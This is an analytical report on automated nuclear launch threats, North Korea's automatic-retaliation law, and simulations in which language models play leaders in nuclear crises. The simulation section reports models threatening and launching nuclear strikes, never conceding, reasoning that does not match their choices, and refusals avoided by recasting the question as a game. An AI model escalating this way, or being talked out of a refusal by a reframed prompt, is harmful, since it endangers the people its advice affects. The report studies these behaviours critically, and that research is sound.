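Automation raised the public's average estimate of p₁ by 12.3 points and of p₀ by a little over 13, so on average people did not think it made crossing Putin's line riskier compared with staying behind it. An automated system might fire by mistake even if NATO backed down, which is, if anything, a reason to expect backing down to offer less safety. Perhaps respondents assumed that Russia would switch the system off once NATO backed down, making the danger brief. Or they may just have found the whole situation more frightening, without comparing the two choices.

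The wording may have contributed too. The automated system would fire if it detected "a NATO missile launch or deployment of strike aircraft", which a reader could take to include a launch unrelated to Estonia. The automated version also adds a second public announcement by Putin. Leaders who make public threats put their reputations at stake, so the announcement might have made the threat more credible even without automation.

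Automation hardly changed the MPs' estimates of the threat's credibility or the risk of error, so neither explains their answers. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two other explanations. MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, since nobody can bargain with it, and may have preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought it would be easier to justify backing down to voters if they could point to something unprecedented. The first explanation is a bit hard to accept, because MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 38.5 per cent even with Putin in control, and anyone determined to avoid the worst outcome would already have backed down. The second seems plausible for politicians, but the survey did not test it.

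The difference could also be due to chance. Nine per cent of 117 is about ten people. A p-value of 0.02 is roughly what would result if 15 MPs moved towards backing down and five moved the other way. If two of those 15 had moved the other way instead, the p-value would have been about 0.18, well above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The experiment needs to be repeated with a larger group of politicians before anyone relies on the finding.

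### From a questionnaire to a crisis

The public samples are larger, but members of the public would not decide whether to defend Estonia. Their views could still influence those who would. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) summarises an experiment on British parliamentarians and on British and American government employees. Public support made them more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a country that had none. This shows that officials respond to public opinion on nuclear questions, although resisting a nuclear threat is a different decision from making a nuclear strike.

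Schwartz and Horowitz also cite a review of 162 paired experiments in which elites and the public almost always reacted in the same direction. But the MPs they surveyed reacted much less than the public did on the central question of credibility.

Respondents face no consequences for a hypothetical answer, and it is hard to say in which direction a real crisis would change it. Britain leads the NATO force stationed in Estonia, so British soldiers might be killed before parliament met. That could make MPs more determined to fight or more anxious to stop. The war in Ukraine is the nearest real comparison. According to reporting that Schwartz and Horowitz cite, American intelligence at one point put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50 per cent if Russia's lines in the south collapsed. The United States kept arming Ukraine, but NATO did not send its own forces to fight.

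Most people's positions on Estonia probably would not depend on who or what controlled the launch. Schwartz and Horowitz call their effects "meaningful but modest" and acknowledge that large percentages of both MPs and the public did not change their views. A small shift could matter if parliament or NATO were almost evenly divided, but an aggressor could hardly count on that when planning an invasion.

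### Would anyone believe the machine exists?

In the experiment, two intelligence agencies confirm that the system is on, so the aggressor doesn't face its hardest problem, which is convincing the target. A real target would have to decide whether to believe Putin's announcement. Leaders dislike giving up control, especially over nuclear weapons, so the target would naturally guess that he had kept it. He would be unlikely to let foreign experts inspect the software, because they might find a weakness.

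If an automated threat works better, a leader has good reason to lie about having the system, because the lie brings the benefit without the danger. Any nuclear power could make the same claim, so the claim by itself proves little. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that a leader caught bluffing would find it harder to convince anyone the next time. This may not worry a leader who is losing a war and needs the threat to work only once.

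They list circumstances that would make the claim more believable. The leader might be desperate or run an autocracy that distrusts its own officers. Advances in AI make the technology more plausible, and spies or intercepted messages might confirm that it exists. In the paper they add that the aggressor could stage a demonstration. A demonstration like the Perimeter exercise of 1984 would show that the equipment can launch a missile, but not that the system was on during the crisis or that the leader had no way to stop it.

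Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a reasonable chance that the system is real might be enough to make a target consider backing down. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, since everyone in the automated group read that the system was on. If the effect shrinks in proportion to belief, a public that thought the claim 25 per cent likely to be true would raise its estimate of nuclear use by about three points instead of 12.3.

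Bluffing also makes a real system more dangerous. If several leaders had falsely claimed to have automated their weapons, NATO might disbelieve the one who was telling the truth and trigger the automated launch with its first air strike. The same could happen if the warning came too late, because NATO aircraft might already be attacking Russian forces when Putin made his announcement.

### What Schwartz and Horowitz propose

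In August 2026 they recommended several responses:

- States could announce in advance that they would impose costs, such as economic sanctions, on any country that intelligence showed to be building an automated launch system.
- Nuclear powers could make their retaliatory forces harder to destroy, so that fear of a first strike gave them less reason to automate.
- Nuclear powers could sign a legally binding ban on automated launch and write it into their own national laws.
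- NATO could use war games to prepare for an automated threat.

They also say that NATO countries should not build such systems, whatever the advantages. They concede that compliance with a ban would be extremely hard, perhaps impossible, to verify, but think that a public promise would give a country more to lose by breaking it.

A serious objection is that the first three measures would do little against the aggressor in Schwartz and Horowitz's scenario. Britain already has missile submarines that can survive an attack, and the automated threat still had some effect on its public and its MPs. Russia can already retaliate too, so it would be automating to keep Estonia, and making its forces safer would not remove that motive. Schwartz and Horowitz limit their argument for safer forces to states that automate for defence. A government that had invaded a NATO member and threatened to bomb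 Britain would also already be facing most of the penalties that other countries could impose, so sanctions for automating or for breaking a ban would add little.

Sanctions might work better if they punished countries for making the threat rather than for having the software. A secret system cannot coerce anyone, so an aggressor has to announce it, and other governments could respond without knowing whether the announcement was true. This would also discourage bluffing, but it would not affect a system kept secret for retaliation, as the Soviet Union's Perimeter was.

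The AI Frontiers article, published two months before these proposals, argues more broadly that researchers and policymakers are so preoccupied with AI launching nuclear weapons that they neglect more realistic threats. NATO could cover both kinds of threat in its war games without Russia's agreement or proof that the machine exists. Planners could, for example, study how to defend Estonia without the missiles and strike aircraft that would trigger a launch. They would also have to persuade the public, because in the 2023 study an explicit nuclear threat reduced support even for military help that stayed within Putin's limits.

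## North Korea's law on automatic nuclear retaliation

The automated threat in Schwartz and Horowitz's survey was fictional, but North Korea adopted a law in September 2022 that requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the system for commanding its nuclear forces. The country's revised constitution lets its leader, Kim Jong Un, delegate the use of nuclear weapons. In May 2026 many news reports conflated the constitution with the 2022 law and described a new constitutional duty to launch if anyone assassinated Kim.

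"Automatically" most likely means that officers would carry out orders written in advance. There is no known public evidence of a machine that would launch the missiles. But such orders can also leave people very little room to think, especially when the orders are as vague as these.

### The 2022 law and the 2026 constitution

North Korea's parliament, the Supreme People's Assembly, adopted the law on 8 September 2022. The state news agency, KCNA, published the text the next day as *Law on DPRK's Policy on Nuclear Forces Promulgated* (2022). A Reuters report from the same day, *Analysis-Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through in new N.Korea nuclear law* (Smith, 2022), quoted the clause on automatic retaliation, so the clause dates from 2022, not 2026.

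The clause on automatic retaliation is in Article 3 of the law, which Lee Sangkyu, a South Korean defence researcher, explains in APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*. The article gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the nuclear forces as head of the State Affairs Commission, the top state body, and sets up a command organisation to help him decide on nuclear use. It also orders an automatic strike if the command system "is placed in danger owing to an attack by hostile forces". We Are The Mighty's *North Korea will automatically launch its nuclear arsenal* (2022) quotes the clause at greater length. The strike would follow an "operation plan decided in advance", and its targets would include the place the attack came from and the enemy's command.

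Article 3 requires a nuclear strike, but another part of the law lists situations in which North Korea may choose to launch one. One is a nuclear or non-nuclear attack on the leadership or the nuclear command (Taipei Times, 2022). *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* (Davenport, 2022) notes that another is an attack on important strategic targets, even if it is only "judged to be on the horizon".

| Text | Date | Command of nuclear weapons |
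|---|---|---|
| Law on nuclear status | April 2013 | Kim, as supreme commander, has the final say |
| Law on nuclear forces policy, Article 3 | September 2022 | Kim has sole command; automatic strike if an attack endangers the command system |
| Constitution, Article 103 | 2023 version | Kim commands all the armed forces, with no separate mention of nuclear ones |
| Constitution, Article 89 | Revised March 2026 | Kim commands the nuclear forces and may delegate their use |

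The last two rows come from Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026), which prints the old and new articles side by side. Parliament approved the revision on 23 March 2026, according to Cole (2026), in *North Korea drops new constitution*, but the outside world first saw the text when the South Korean government released a copy in early May. North Korea posted its own on 10 November, and Reddy (2026), in *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*, found that it confirmed the earlier reports. (Cole dates the posting a day later.)

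Article 89 does not mention Kim's death and does not oblige anyone to launch. On 9 May, however, *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed a *Telegraph* report that the constitution now required retaliation if someone assassinated Kim. Financial Express' *What is North Korea’s new Constitution amendment on ‘automatic’ nuclear response* quoted a "revised Article 3" of the nuclear law as evidence, but Smith had reported the same words in 2022. Article 3 of the constitution defines who is a citizen, according to the English translation in *Constitution of the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea (2026)* (Pyongyang Examiner, 2026).

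The reports were partly right about the danger. Killing Kim would almost certainly count as endangering the command system, so the 2022 law already called for a nuclear strike in that case. But the law also calls for a strike if Kim is alive and only his command system is in danger, which the headlines left out.

### Standing orders or a machine

Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, told Smith in 2022 that a technical system like the Soviet Union's Perimeter seemed unlikely in North Korea for the time being. He expected the country to rely on "organizational steps" instead. For example, a senior party official might confirm that Kim had died in the war, which would authorise the release of nuclear weapons.

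Lee took the opposite view in his APLN commentary. He thought that reading delegation into Article 3 went too far and that the clause probably meant a system like Perimeter. He added that this would depend on North Korea's technology and that the country would probably try to build such a system in the long term.

Panda's reading fits the public evidence better. The law refers to a plan decided in advance, which could easily be a sealed order. According to Han's *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (2026), North Korea also rehearses nuclear strikes with people who must check that an order is genuine. In 2026 the constitution named an organisation of people to whom Kim could hand his authority, which Lee could not have known when he wrote.

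The trigger would also be hard to automate. Perimeter's trigger requires nuclear explosions, which sensors can detect. North Korea's law applies to any attack that endangers the command system, including a conventional one, and no sensor can measure that danger. A machine could detect that a communication line had gone dead, but a power cut would also disable the line, so a person would have to judge the cause.

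This evidence does not rule out a secret automated launch system. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Kim told a party congress in February 2026 to develop artificial intelligence for defence, though nothing public connects that instruction with launch decisions. Outsiders know very little about how North Korea commands its nuclear forces, and Davenport notes that its parliament is largely symbolic, so a law would hardly stop Kim from departing from it.

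### Whether Kim has delegated anything

*Quick Take*, from 38 North, an American website that specialises in North Korea, argues that Article 89 probably changed nothing in practice. In its view, North Korea has most likely had plans for delegation for years and wrote them into the 2022 law, and the constitution only publicised them. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, calls Article 89 North Korea's first mention of delegation in its nuclear command. The two accounts are compatible, because a new text can be the first to mention an old practice explicitly. But the 2022 clause does not specify who would order the automatic strike, so 38 North is inferring delegation from it.

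Delegation is also optional. The institute writes at one point that Kim "should" delegate, but its own translation of Article 89 uses "may", as does 38 North's account. The institute concedes that nobody knows whether Kim would be willing to delegate.

The timing of any delegation matters because Kim cannot delegate after he is dead. If he delegated in peacetime, officers could already launch without him, and there would be a daily risk of an unauthorised or mistaken strike. If he planned to delegate only in a crisis, a surprise attack might kill him first. The officers would then have the automatic clause and the plan but not his personal authorisation, and they would have to decide whether the plan was enough. 38 North describes the power to delegate as one for a crisis and for a counterstrike, but the sentence in Article 89 contains neither limit.

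Kim appoints the members of the nuclear command, according to Bulin in *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*. Lee expects them to include senior figures from the party, the State Affairs Commission and the military. Many of them would probably be near Kim or in well-known headquarters during a crisis, so one wave of missiles could kill both Kim and the people to whom he delegates authority. To make retaliation certain, he would have to give authority to officers further away, whom he knows less well and has less reason to trust.

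The Institute for the Study of War thinks North Korea is increasing this pressure by dispersing its weapons. Han puts the arsenal at about 60 to 100 weapons. Mobile launchers hidden in remote valleys are harder to destroy, but they are also more likely to lose contact with Pyongyang. A launcher that loses contact is useless for retaliation unless its crew already has orders. A leader who distrusts his officers might eventually prefer a machine, which is a reason to take Lee's forecast seriously.

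### Fear of a strike on the leadership

South Korea's plans give Kim good reason to worry. Its "Kill Chain" plan, which Kim named in his speech on the 2022 law, calls for pre-emptive strikes on North Korean missiles, and possibly on senior leaders, if a North Korean attack looks imminent. Another plan, "Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation", would target the leadership and main military facilities. American and South Korean forces have simulated an attack on the leadership in joint exercises, according to Davenport. Both governments say they do not seek to overthrow Kim by force, but Smith cites a book by the journalist Bob Woodward reporting that the Trump administration privately updated plans for such an attack in 2017.

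Events in 2026 made the fear more concrete. American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. On 28 February Israel, with American support, killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and about 40 important military officials. Bulin considers the constitutional changes a likely response to these events. According to the Financial Express, Andrei Lankov, a historian of North Korea in Seoul, said that "Iran was the wake-up call".

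The war in Iran cannot explain the automatic clause, which was already three and a half years old when Khamenei died. It could explain why North Korea wrote delegation into its constitution 23 days after his death, but the only evidence for this is the timing. 38 North thinks the text released in May probably combines the March 2026 changes with others that parliament had made since 2021. If so, the delegation clause may also predate the war. Lankov suggested that the policy might have existed unofficially before, but the automatic strike was already in a published law.

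Panda sees the law as a message to Washington and Seoul that killing Kim would not prevent nuclear retaliation. The threat may well deter a small raid on the leadership. If Kim is confident that his forces would retaliate even if he were killed, he might also be less quick to launch, as Perimeter's defenders say of Soviet leaders. But the law permits him to launch first, so it is little evidence that he intends to wait.

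An enemy that had already decided to fight, however, might respond to the law by planning a bigger first attack, which is what North Korea fears. If killing Kim alone would trigger a nuclear strike, planners would want to destroy the launchers, headquarters and communications at the same moment. The Institute for the Study of War also worries that a more secure deterrent could encourage Kim to take more risks on the peninsula.

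South Korea plans to strike if a North Korean launch looks imminent, and North Korea may strike if an attack on its strategic targets looks imminent. Dispersing launchers to protect them can look like preparing to fire them, so a defensive step by either side could trigger the other's plan.

Neither side would have long to find out. The missiles that North Korea tested on 20 August 2026 flew 300 to 320 km and reached a height of 90 km, the Institute for the Study of War reports. South Korea's defence minister thought they were probably a type that can carry nuclear warheads. Ignoring air resistance and the time the engine burns, a missile that climbs to height h is in flight for about

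t = 2√(2h/g)

where g is the acceleration of gravity. For 90 km this gives 271 seconds, or four and a half minutes. An American president facing missiles from Russia has more time than that just to deliberate.

### How the orders could go wrong

The word "danger" is probably the law's worst feature. A command system can be in danger before any bomb hits it, and officers could reasonably disagree about whether a jammed radio, a cyberattack or aircraft approaching Pyongyang counted. Kim's confirmed death, as in Panda's example, would be a fairly clear condition by comparison. APLN describes North Korea's early warning as weak, so officers would often have to decide without good information about what was coming.

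An enemy could also meet the condition unintentionally. In any large conventional war, South Korea and the United States would try to destroy radars, communications and headquarters to stop artillery fire on Seoul. Some of those communications links may also carry nuclear orders. Han says that North Korea is integrating its nuclear forces into its other military operations, which makes shared links more likely. Bombing a telephone exchange to silence the artillery could then trigger the automatic clause, even if nobody in Seoul or Washington meant to threaten Kim's nuclear weapons.

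The crew of a launcher that loses contact faces a harder problem, because broken communications look much the same whether Kim is dead or a cable has been cut. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an attack kills Kim on the first day of a war. If it does, the crew hears nothing more. If he survives, there is still a 50 per cent chance that bombing has cut the crew off. The chance that a silent radio means he is dead is then

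0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 18%

A crew that launched would be wrong about Kim more than four times out of five. Now suppose the crew waits three days, by which time a living leader would have restored contact in 95 per cent of cases:

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 69%

The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how much a crew could learn by waiting. The law rules out waiting because it orders the strike "immediately", and in this respect that word is more dangerous than "automatically". British submarine commanders, by contrast, can take days to establish what has happened.

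The crew of a mobile launcher would find it hard to wait in any case, because they would know that South Korea was hunting for the launcher and that they might lose it and their lives if they hesitated. If they held back and Kim turned out to be alive, they might have to explain to him why they had disobeyed. Lankov expects North Korean officers to follow an order to retaliate because they would regard any foreign attack as a threat to their existence. He may well be right, but no one can test how officers would behave once Kim, whom they feared, was dead.

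Broken communications would also stop Kim from cancelling the strike if he survived the first attack. If he wanted a ceasefire, he would have to reach every crew working from the plan before it fired.

Such an arrangement still needs people to carry it out, which is its one clear advantage over a machine. An officer might notice that Pyongyang's radio was still broadcasting, or might refuse to act. But the law gives officers no permission to wait, and there is no sign that North Korea has trained anyone to use such judgement.

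### Haeil, the underwater drone

North Korea also claims to have an uncrewed nuclear weapon that could keep travelling after losing contact with the leadership. Haeil ("tsunami" in Korean) is an underwater drone that resembles a much smaller, slower version of Russia's Poseidon. North Korean state media revealed it in March 2023 and said it could destroy naval groups and ports by setting off a radioactive tsunami. A ship could tow it out to sea, or a crew could launch it from the coast.

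State media described three tests that spring:

| Test in 2023 | Claimed time underwater | Claimed distance |
|---|---|---|
| Haeil, 21–23 March | 59 hours 12 minutes | Not given |
| Haeil-1, 25–27 March | 41 hours 27 minutes | 600 km |
| Haeil-2, 4–7 April | 71 hours 6 minutes | 1,000 km |

In January 2024 North Korea announced that it had tested another version, Haeil-5-23, in response to naval exercises by the United States, South Korea and Japan. It gave almost no details.

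South Korea's military said in 2023 that North Korea's claims were probably exaggerated and might be fabricated. North Korea released photographs of a large torpedo-shaped object and of an explosion at sea. These are reasonable evidence that it has built something and detonated a charge, but not that the object travelled for three days, can navigate to a port, or can carry a working North Korean nuclear warhead. The claim that it could cause a tsunami is doubtful for the same reasons as the claim about Poseidon, though a nuclear explosion in a harbour would be terrible even without a tsunami.

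The claimed figures are at least consistent, since both distances imply an average speed of about 14 km per hour, or less than 8 knots. At that speed a Haeil would need about a day and a half to travel the 500 km or so from Wonsan, on North Korea's east coast, to the South Korean port of Busan. A ballistic missile would get there in minutes, so Haeil is poorly suited to an immediate strike. But it might appeal to Kim because it could already be at sea if South Korea destroyed his launchers.

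Using Haeil that way would create the same recall problem as Poseidon. State media said the first Haeil travelled at a depth of 80 to 150 m, which is too deep for ordinary naval radio. If an officer launched one after losing contact with Pyongyang and then learned that Kim was alive, the officer probably could not call it back.

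## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

The North Korean law and Lowther and McGiffin's proposal both rely on responses that people choose in advance. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could choose a response that nobody planned. Since 2024, researchers have put such models in charge of imaginary countries to see what they do in a crisis. The models often threaten nuclear strikes and sometimes carry them out, but how often they do either varies so much with the simulation's rules and the wording of the prompt that no single figure describes it.

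### The 2024 war games

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama-2-Chat. Each model acted for the leaders of invented nations, choosing actions that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. Some games began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others began with no initial conflict. The models wrote up to 250 words of reasoning before each decision, according to the team's brief for Stanford University's AI institute, HAI.

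All five models escalated early on, sometimes suddenly. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes in its summary of the results that peaceful actions were more common than escalation and that nuclear strikes were rare.

### Payne's tournament

The best-known study since then, Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), had much more nuclear escalation. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One country had more nuclear warheads and the other had a larger army. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

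On each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and chose an actual one, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from a ladder of 30 options: eight kinds of concession, a return to pre-crisis positions, 11 diplomatic, economic and conventional military steps, and ten nuclear ones. The side that chose the higher rung gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

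The table shows how often each model reached each of four levels of the ladder. The percentages are out of 14 because a model's game against itself counts twice.

| Model | Nuclear signalling or higher | Tactical strike or higher | Strategic threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

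The last column is misleading for GPT-5.2, which never chose all-out war. Payne included random accidents that could push any nuclear action up by one to three rungs. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in another, and the accident rule turned both into attacks on the enemy's capital and cities. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

Most news reports quoted a figure of 95 per cent, but they differ on what it measures. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) reports that the models threatened nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of scenarios. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* refers in its headline to strikes rather than threats, and notes that the study has not been peer reviewed. The paper uses the figure twice, for games in which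 both sides made nuclear signals and for games in which at least one side reached the tactical rung or higher.

The second of these probably overstates nuclear use slightly. A threat to destroy cities ranks above a single tactical strike on the ladder, so a model that only made the threat still counts. Payne mentions three strategic threats made before either side had crossed the tactical threshold, so the number of games with a nuclear explosion may be a little below 20 out of 21, which is still very high. The clear exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which lasted 40 turns without going beyond signalling.

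None of the models chose any of the eight concessions in roughly 650 decisions. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times. Payne counts this as reducing the violence rather than conceding, though for the side that had started the crisis it would be a withdrawal.

Nuclear threats seldom made an opponent de-escalate. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that opponents de-escalated 25 per cent of the time after nuclear use, but in the paper this figure covers all nuclear-level actions, including mere signals. For tactical strikes and above, the paper gives 18 per cent in one place and 14 per cent in another. It does not give the rate after conventional moves, so it is hard to tell whether nuclear threats made de-escalation less likely.

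The accidental escalations may be the most worrying result. They occurred in 18 of the 21 games, and opponents usually took them for deliberate aggression. No model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the prompts had raised the possibility.

### What the deadlines did

Nine of the games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and 12 had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns. In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 typically went no further than moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and it lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it typically went as far as threatening cities, and it won six out of eight. The other two models' average level of escalation was nearly the same in both groups.

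Payne concludes that a model can look safe in one setting and behave aggressively in another, so testers should vary the time frame. This is good advice, but the deadline may not have caused the whole change, because the scenarios with deadlines also had more frightening prompts. One said that the side that hesitated "faces total annihilation", and another that defeat would mean prison or execution for the country's leaders. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two effects. He also says that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier runs of the first of these scenarios, when the deadline was not enforced. That suggests the deadline did matter, although those runs are not in his list of the 21 games.

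A deadline in these games also differs from a president's decision time because it limits the number of turns, not the minutes available for thinking. The game ends after the last turn and the side with more territory wins, so nobody can retaliate against a nuclear strike on that turn, whereas a real enemy could still respond. In a contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind on the final turn, wrote that there was "no future turn to recover", fired a tactical nuclear weapon and won.

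### Fast decisions and careful ones

The models in Payne's games wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, or some 1,200 per decision. A model can write 1,200 words in well under a minute, but an adviser would need about five minutes to read them, which is most of the seven minutes that a president has in Blair's timeline.

The speed of a decision therefore does not determine its quality, and long reasoning did not reliably produce restraint. In one game, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and threatened the enemy's cities on the same turn. A model's written reasons may also not be what drives its choices. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 repeatedly described how its restraint was losing the game but remained restrained.

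Asking a model to write out its analysis can even make a launch more likely. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the last move in a ten-round contest between two fictional countries. Each model advised the only country with nuclear weapons, and the prompt said that that country's leaders expected to win and that the enemy could not retaliate. In one version, the country was already winning comfortably and did not need a nuclear strike, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched one in 40 per cent of runs. The rate rose to 93 per cent when Touchent added an instruction to write out all its analysis in English. When the instruction specified Japanese instead, the rate was 37 per cent.

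The content of the reasoning seems to matter more than the amount. In the 30 English runs without the extra instruction, Claude launched in one of the 13 answers that used moral vocabulary and in 11 of the 17 that did not. Touchent cautions that this does not prove the moral language caused the restraint, since the model produces its reasons and its decision together.

Extra time has benefits besides allowing more thought. A panellist quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable report *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) pointed out that slow responses and diplomatic contacts between people can help calm a crisis. A model that decided within a minute would also decide before radar could confirm an attack.

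The first-strike scenario was the closest thing to launch on warning in Payne's games. According to its prompt, intelligence agencies had "high confidence" that the enemy was about to attack, and failing to strike first meant certain destruction. The background material described the same intelligence as moderate, with significant gaps. Claude pointed to those gaps, returned its forces to their pre-crisis positions on the first turn and eventually won. In another game, Gemini chose all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn. One game each is weak evidence of how the two models would usually behave, and no game included a false sensor reading. The tournament therefore can't show how often a language model would launch on a false alarm like those of 1979 or 1983.

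### How much the game decides

The most obvious objection to these studies is that the games encourage escalation. Payne's scoring rewards the side that picks the higher rung, and one side's gain is always the other's loss. Players lose military forces in nuclear strikes, but the score does not count dead civilians. Models were warned in one scenario that allies would defect if the leader appeared weak, and told in another that the nuclear taboo existed for good reason but that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation. A concession would usually have been a bad move in these games, so the lack of concessions is weak evidence about whether the same models would advise one in a real crisis.

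Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently under the same rules, so the rules cannot have determined the results. This is a fair argument that the rules don't explain the differences between the models, but they could still have increased nuclear use by all three.

The rules of a simulation can affect how often language models win with nuclear weapons. *Age of LLM* (2026) describes a strategy game made for testing language models, in which all 18 matches under the early rules ended in a nuclear victory. After rule changes that included making enemy bases easier to destroy with conventional forces, 28 of 36 matches ended that way.

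*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest study so far, avoids several of these problems. Researchers from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by specialists. They used real countries, put the options in random order and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the half of the scenarios that concerned escalation, the models could choose no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

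GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 experiments, so its results show how much depends on the test.

| Test | Situation | GPT-5.2's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Touchent | Told to win; enemy cannot retaliate | Launched in all 90 English runs |
| Payne, with deadline | Rival nuclear power; game ends after a set turn | Reached the tactical rung or higher in 8 of 8 games |
| Payne, open-ended | Rival nuclear power; up to 40 turns | Reached the tactical rung in 1 of 6 games |
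| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation to a real country | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

Part of the gap comes from counting whole games in some rows and single answers in others. A model that chose nuclear use 2 per cent of the time would do so at least once in an 11-turn game with a probability of

1 − 0.98¹¹ ≈ 20%

That is far below eight games out of eight. Most of the difference must come from the situations and the rules. In Payne's games, for example, an opponent could provoke the model turn after turn.

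Models that readily launch in a simulation, where nobody dies, might refuse to do so in a real crisis. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. But such refusals look like weak protection, since rewording the question was enough to avoid them, and they were rare in the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, which asked about nuclear policy without presenting it as a game.

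### Comparing models with people

Human players escalate in war games too. In Proud Prophet, a 1983 Pentagon exercise, limited nuclear strikes led to an all-out exchange, according to the strategist Paul Bracken, who took part. Payne calls his models' rate of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but those standards come from real crises, in which leaders were afraid. It would be better to compare the models with people playing the same game, but none of the studies by Payne, Touchent, or Jensen and colleagues included human players.

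*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), the main direct comparison of language models with human experts, is older and did not include nuclear options. It gave national security experts and language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan. Payne describes the models as "significantly more aggressive" than the experts. Jensen and colleagues summarise the result more mildly, saying that models can be more aggressive and that their answers shift when the scenario changes. The prompt told the models to behave as much like humans as possible, so some of the aggression may come from their imitation of how people act in war games.

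*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) has since tested models in simulations used for educational and professional training. Similar exercises would suit a comparison of models and people in nuclear crises, because people already play them.

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) refers to the "alarming headlines" that followed Payne's study. The danger those headlines suggest is not imminent, since no state is known to have given a language model authority to launch nuclear weapons, and Payne says that nobody proposes doing so.

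### Models as advisers

The usual reply is that a model could influence a launch without having authority over it. A former American official told ChinaTalk that AI might recommend options and targets to a president during a nuclear war. The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues is more informative about this use than Payne's tournament, because it tested the models' recommendations and did not reward winning.

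Its results are less reassuring about nuclear threats than about nuclear use. Depending on the model, between 8 and 22 per cent of the answers on escalation recommended a nuclear threat. Some prompts had extra sentences saying that the country's survival was at risk and raising the option of a strategic nuclear strike. These sentences increased the combined rate of recommendations for nuclear threats or use by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models. An official who described a crisis in more desperate terms could therefore get more aggressive advice from some models, and might mistake it for independent support for an opinion that was already in the question.

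The advice was also inconsistent. All five answers to the same question agreed in only 43 per cent of the escalation cases. In 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some of its answers and something milder in others. For DeepSeek, the figure was 42 per cent. An officer who asked once would see a single well-argued answer and would not know that a second might contradict it. Asking several times would easily expose the inconsistency, but consistent answers would not show that the advice was good. Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of cases.

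Governments might also use models to predict an enemy's actions. On average, the models tested chose a nuclear threat or strike 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference a bias, because countries have different nuclear policies. But South Korea's plans call for striking first when a launch looks imminent. If the models exaggerate North Korea's readiness to use nuclear weapons, South Korean planners who relied on them could expect a launch that Kim Jong Un did not intend, and might therefore strike first.

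## Promises and laws to keep humans in control of nuclear use

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association, which tracks these promises, lists none by Israel or by North Korea, whose 2022 law calls for automatic retaliation. Nearly all of the promises are political statements that a government could drop without breaking a law or a treaty. Most also cover only the decision, so an official could ask a language model for advice in a crisis, follow it and sign the order without violating them.

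### What governments have promised

| Date | Who | Key words | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Britain | "human political control" of nuclear weapons "at all times" | Defence AI strategy |
| August 2022 | US, Britain, France | Human "control and involvement" in all critical actions | Joint paper for a Non-Proliferation Treaty conference |
| October 2022 | US | A human "in the loop" for all critical actions | Nuclear posture review |
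| November 2024 | US, China | Human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Statement by Presidents Biden and Xi |
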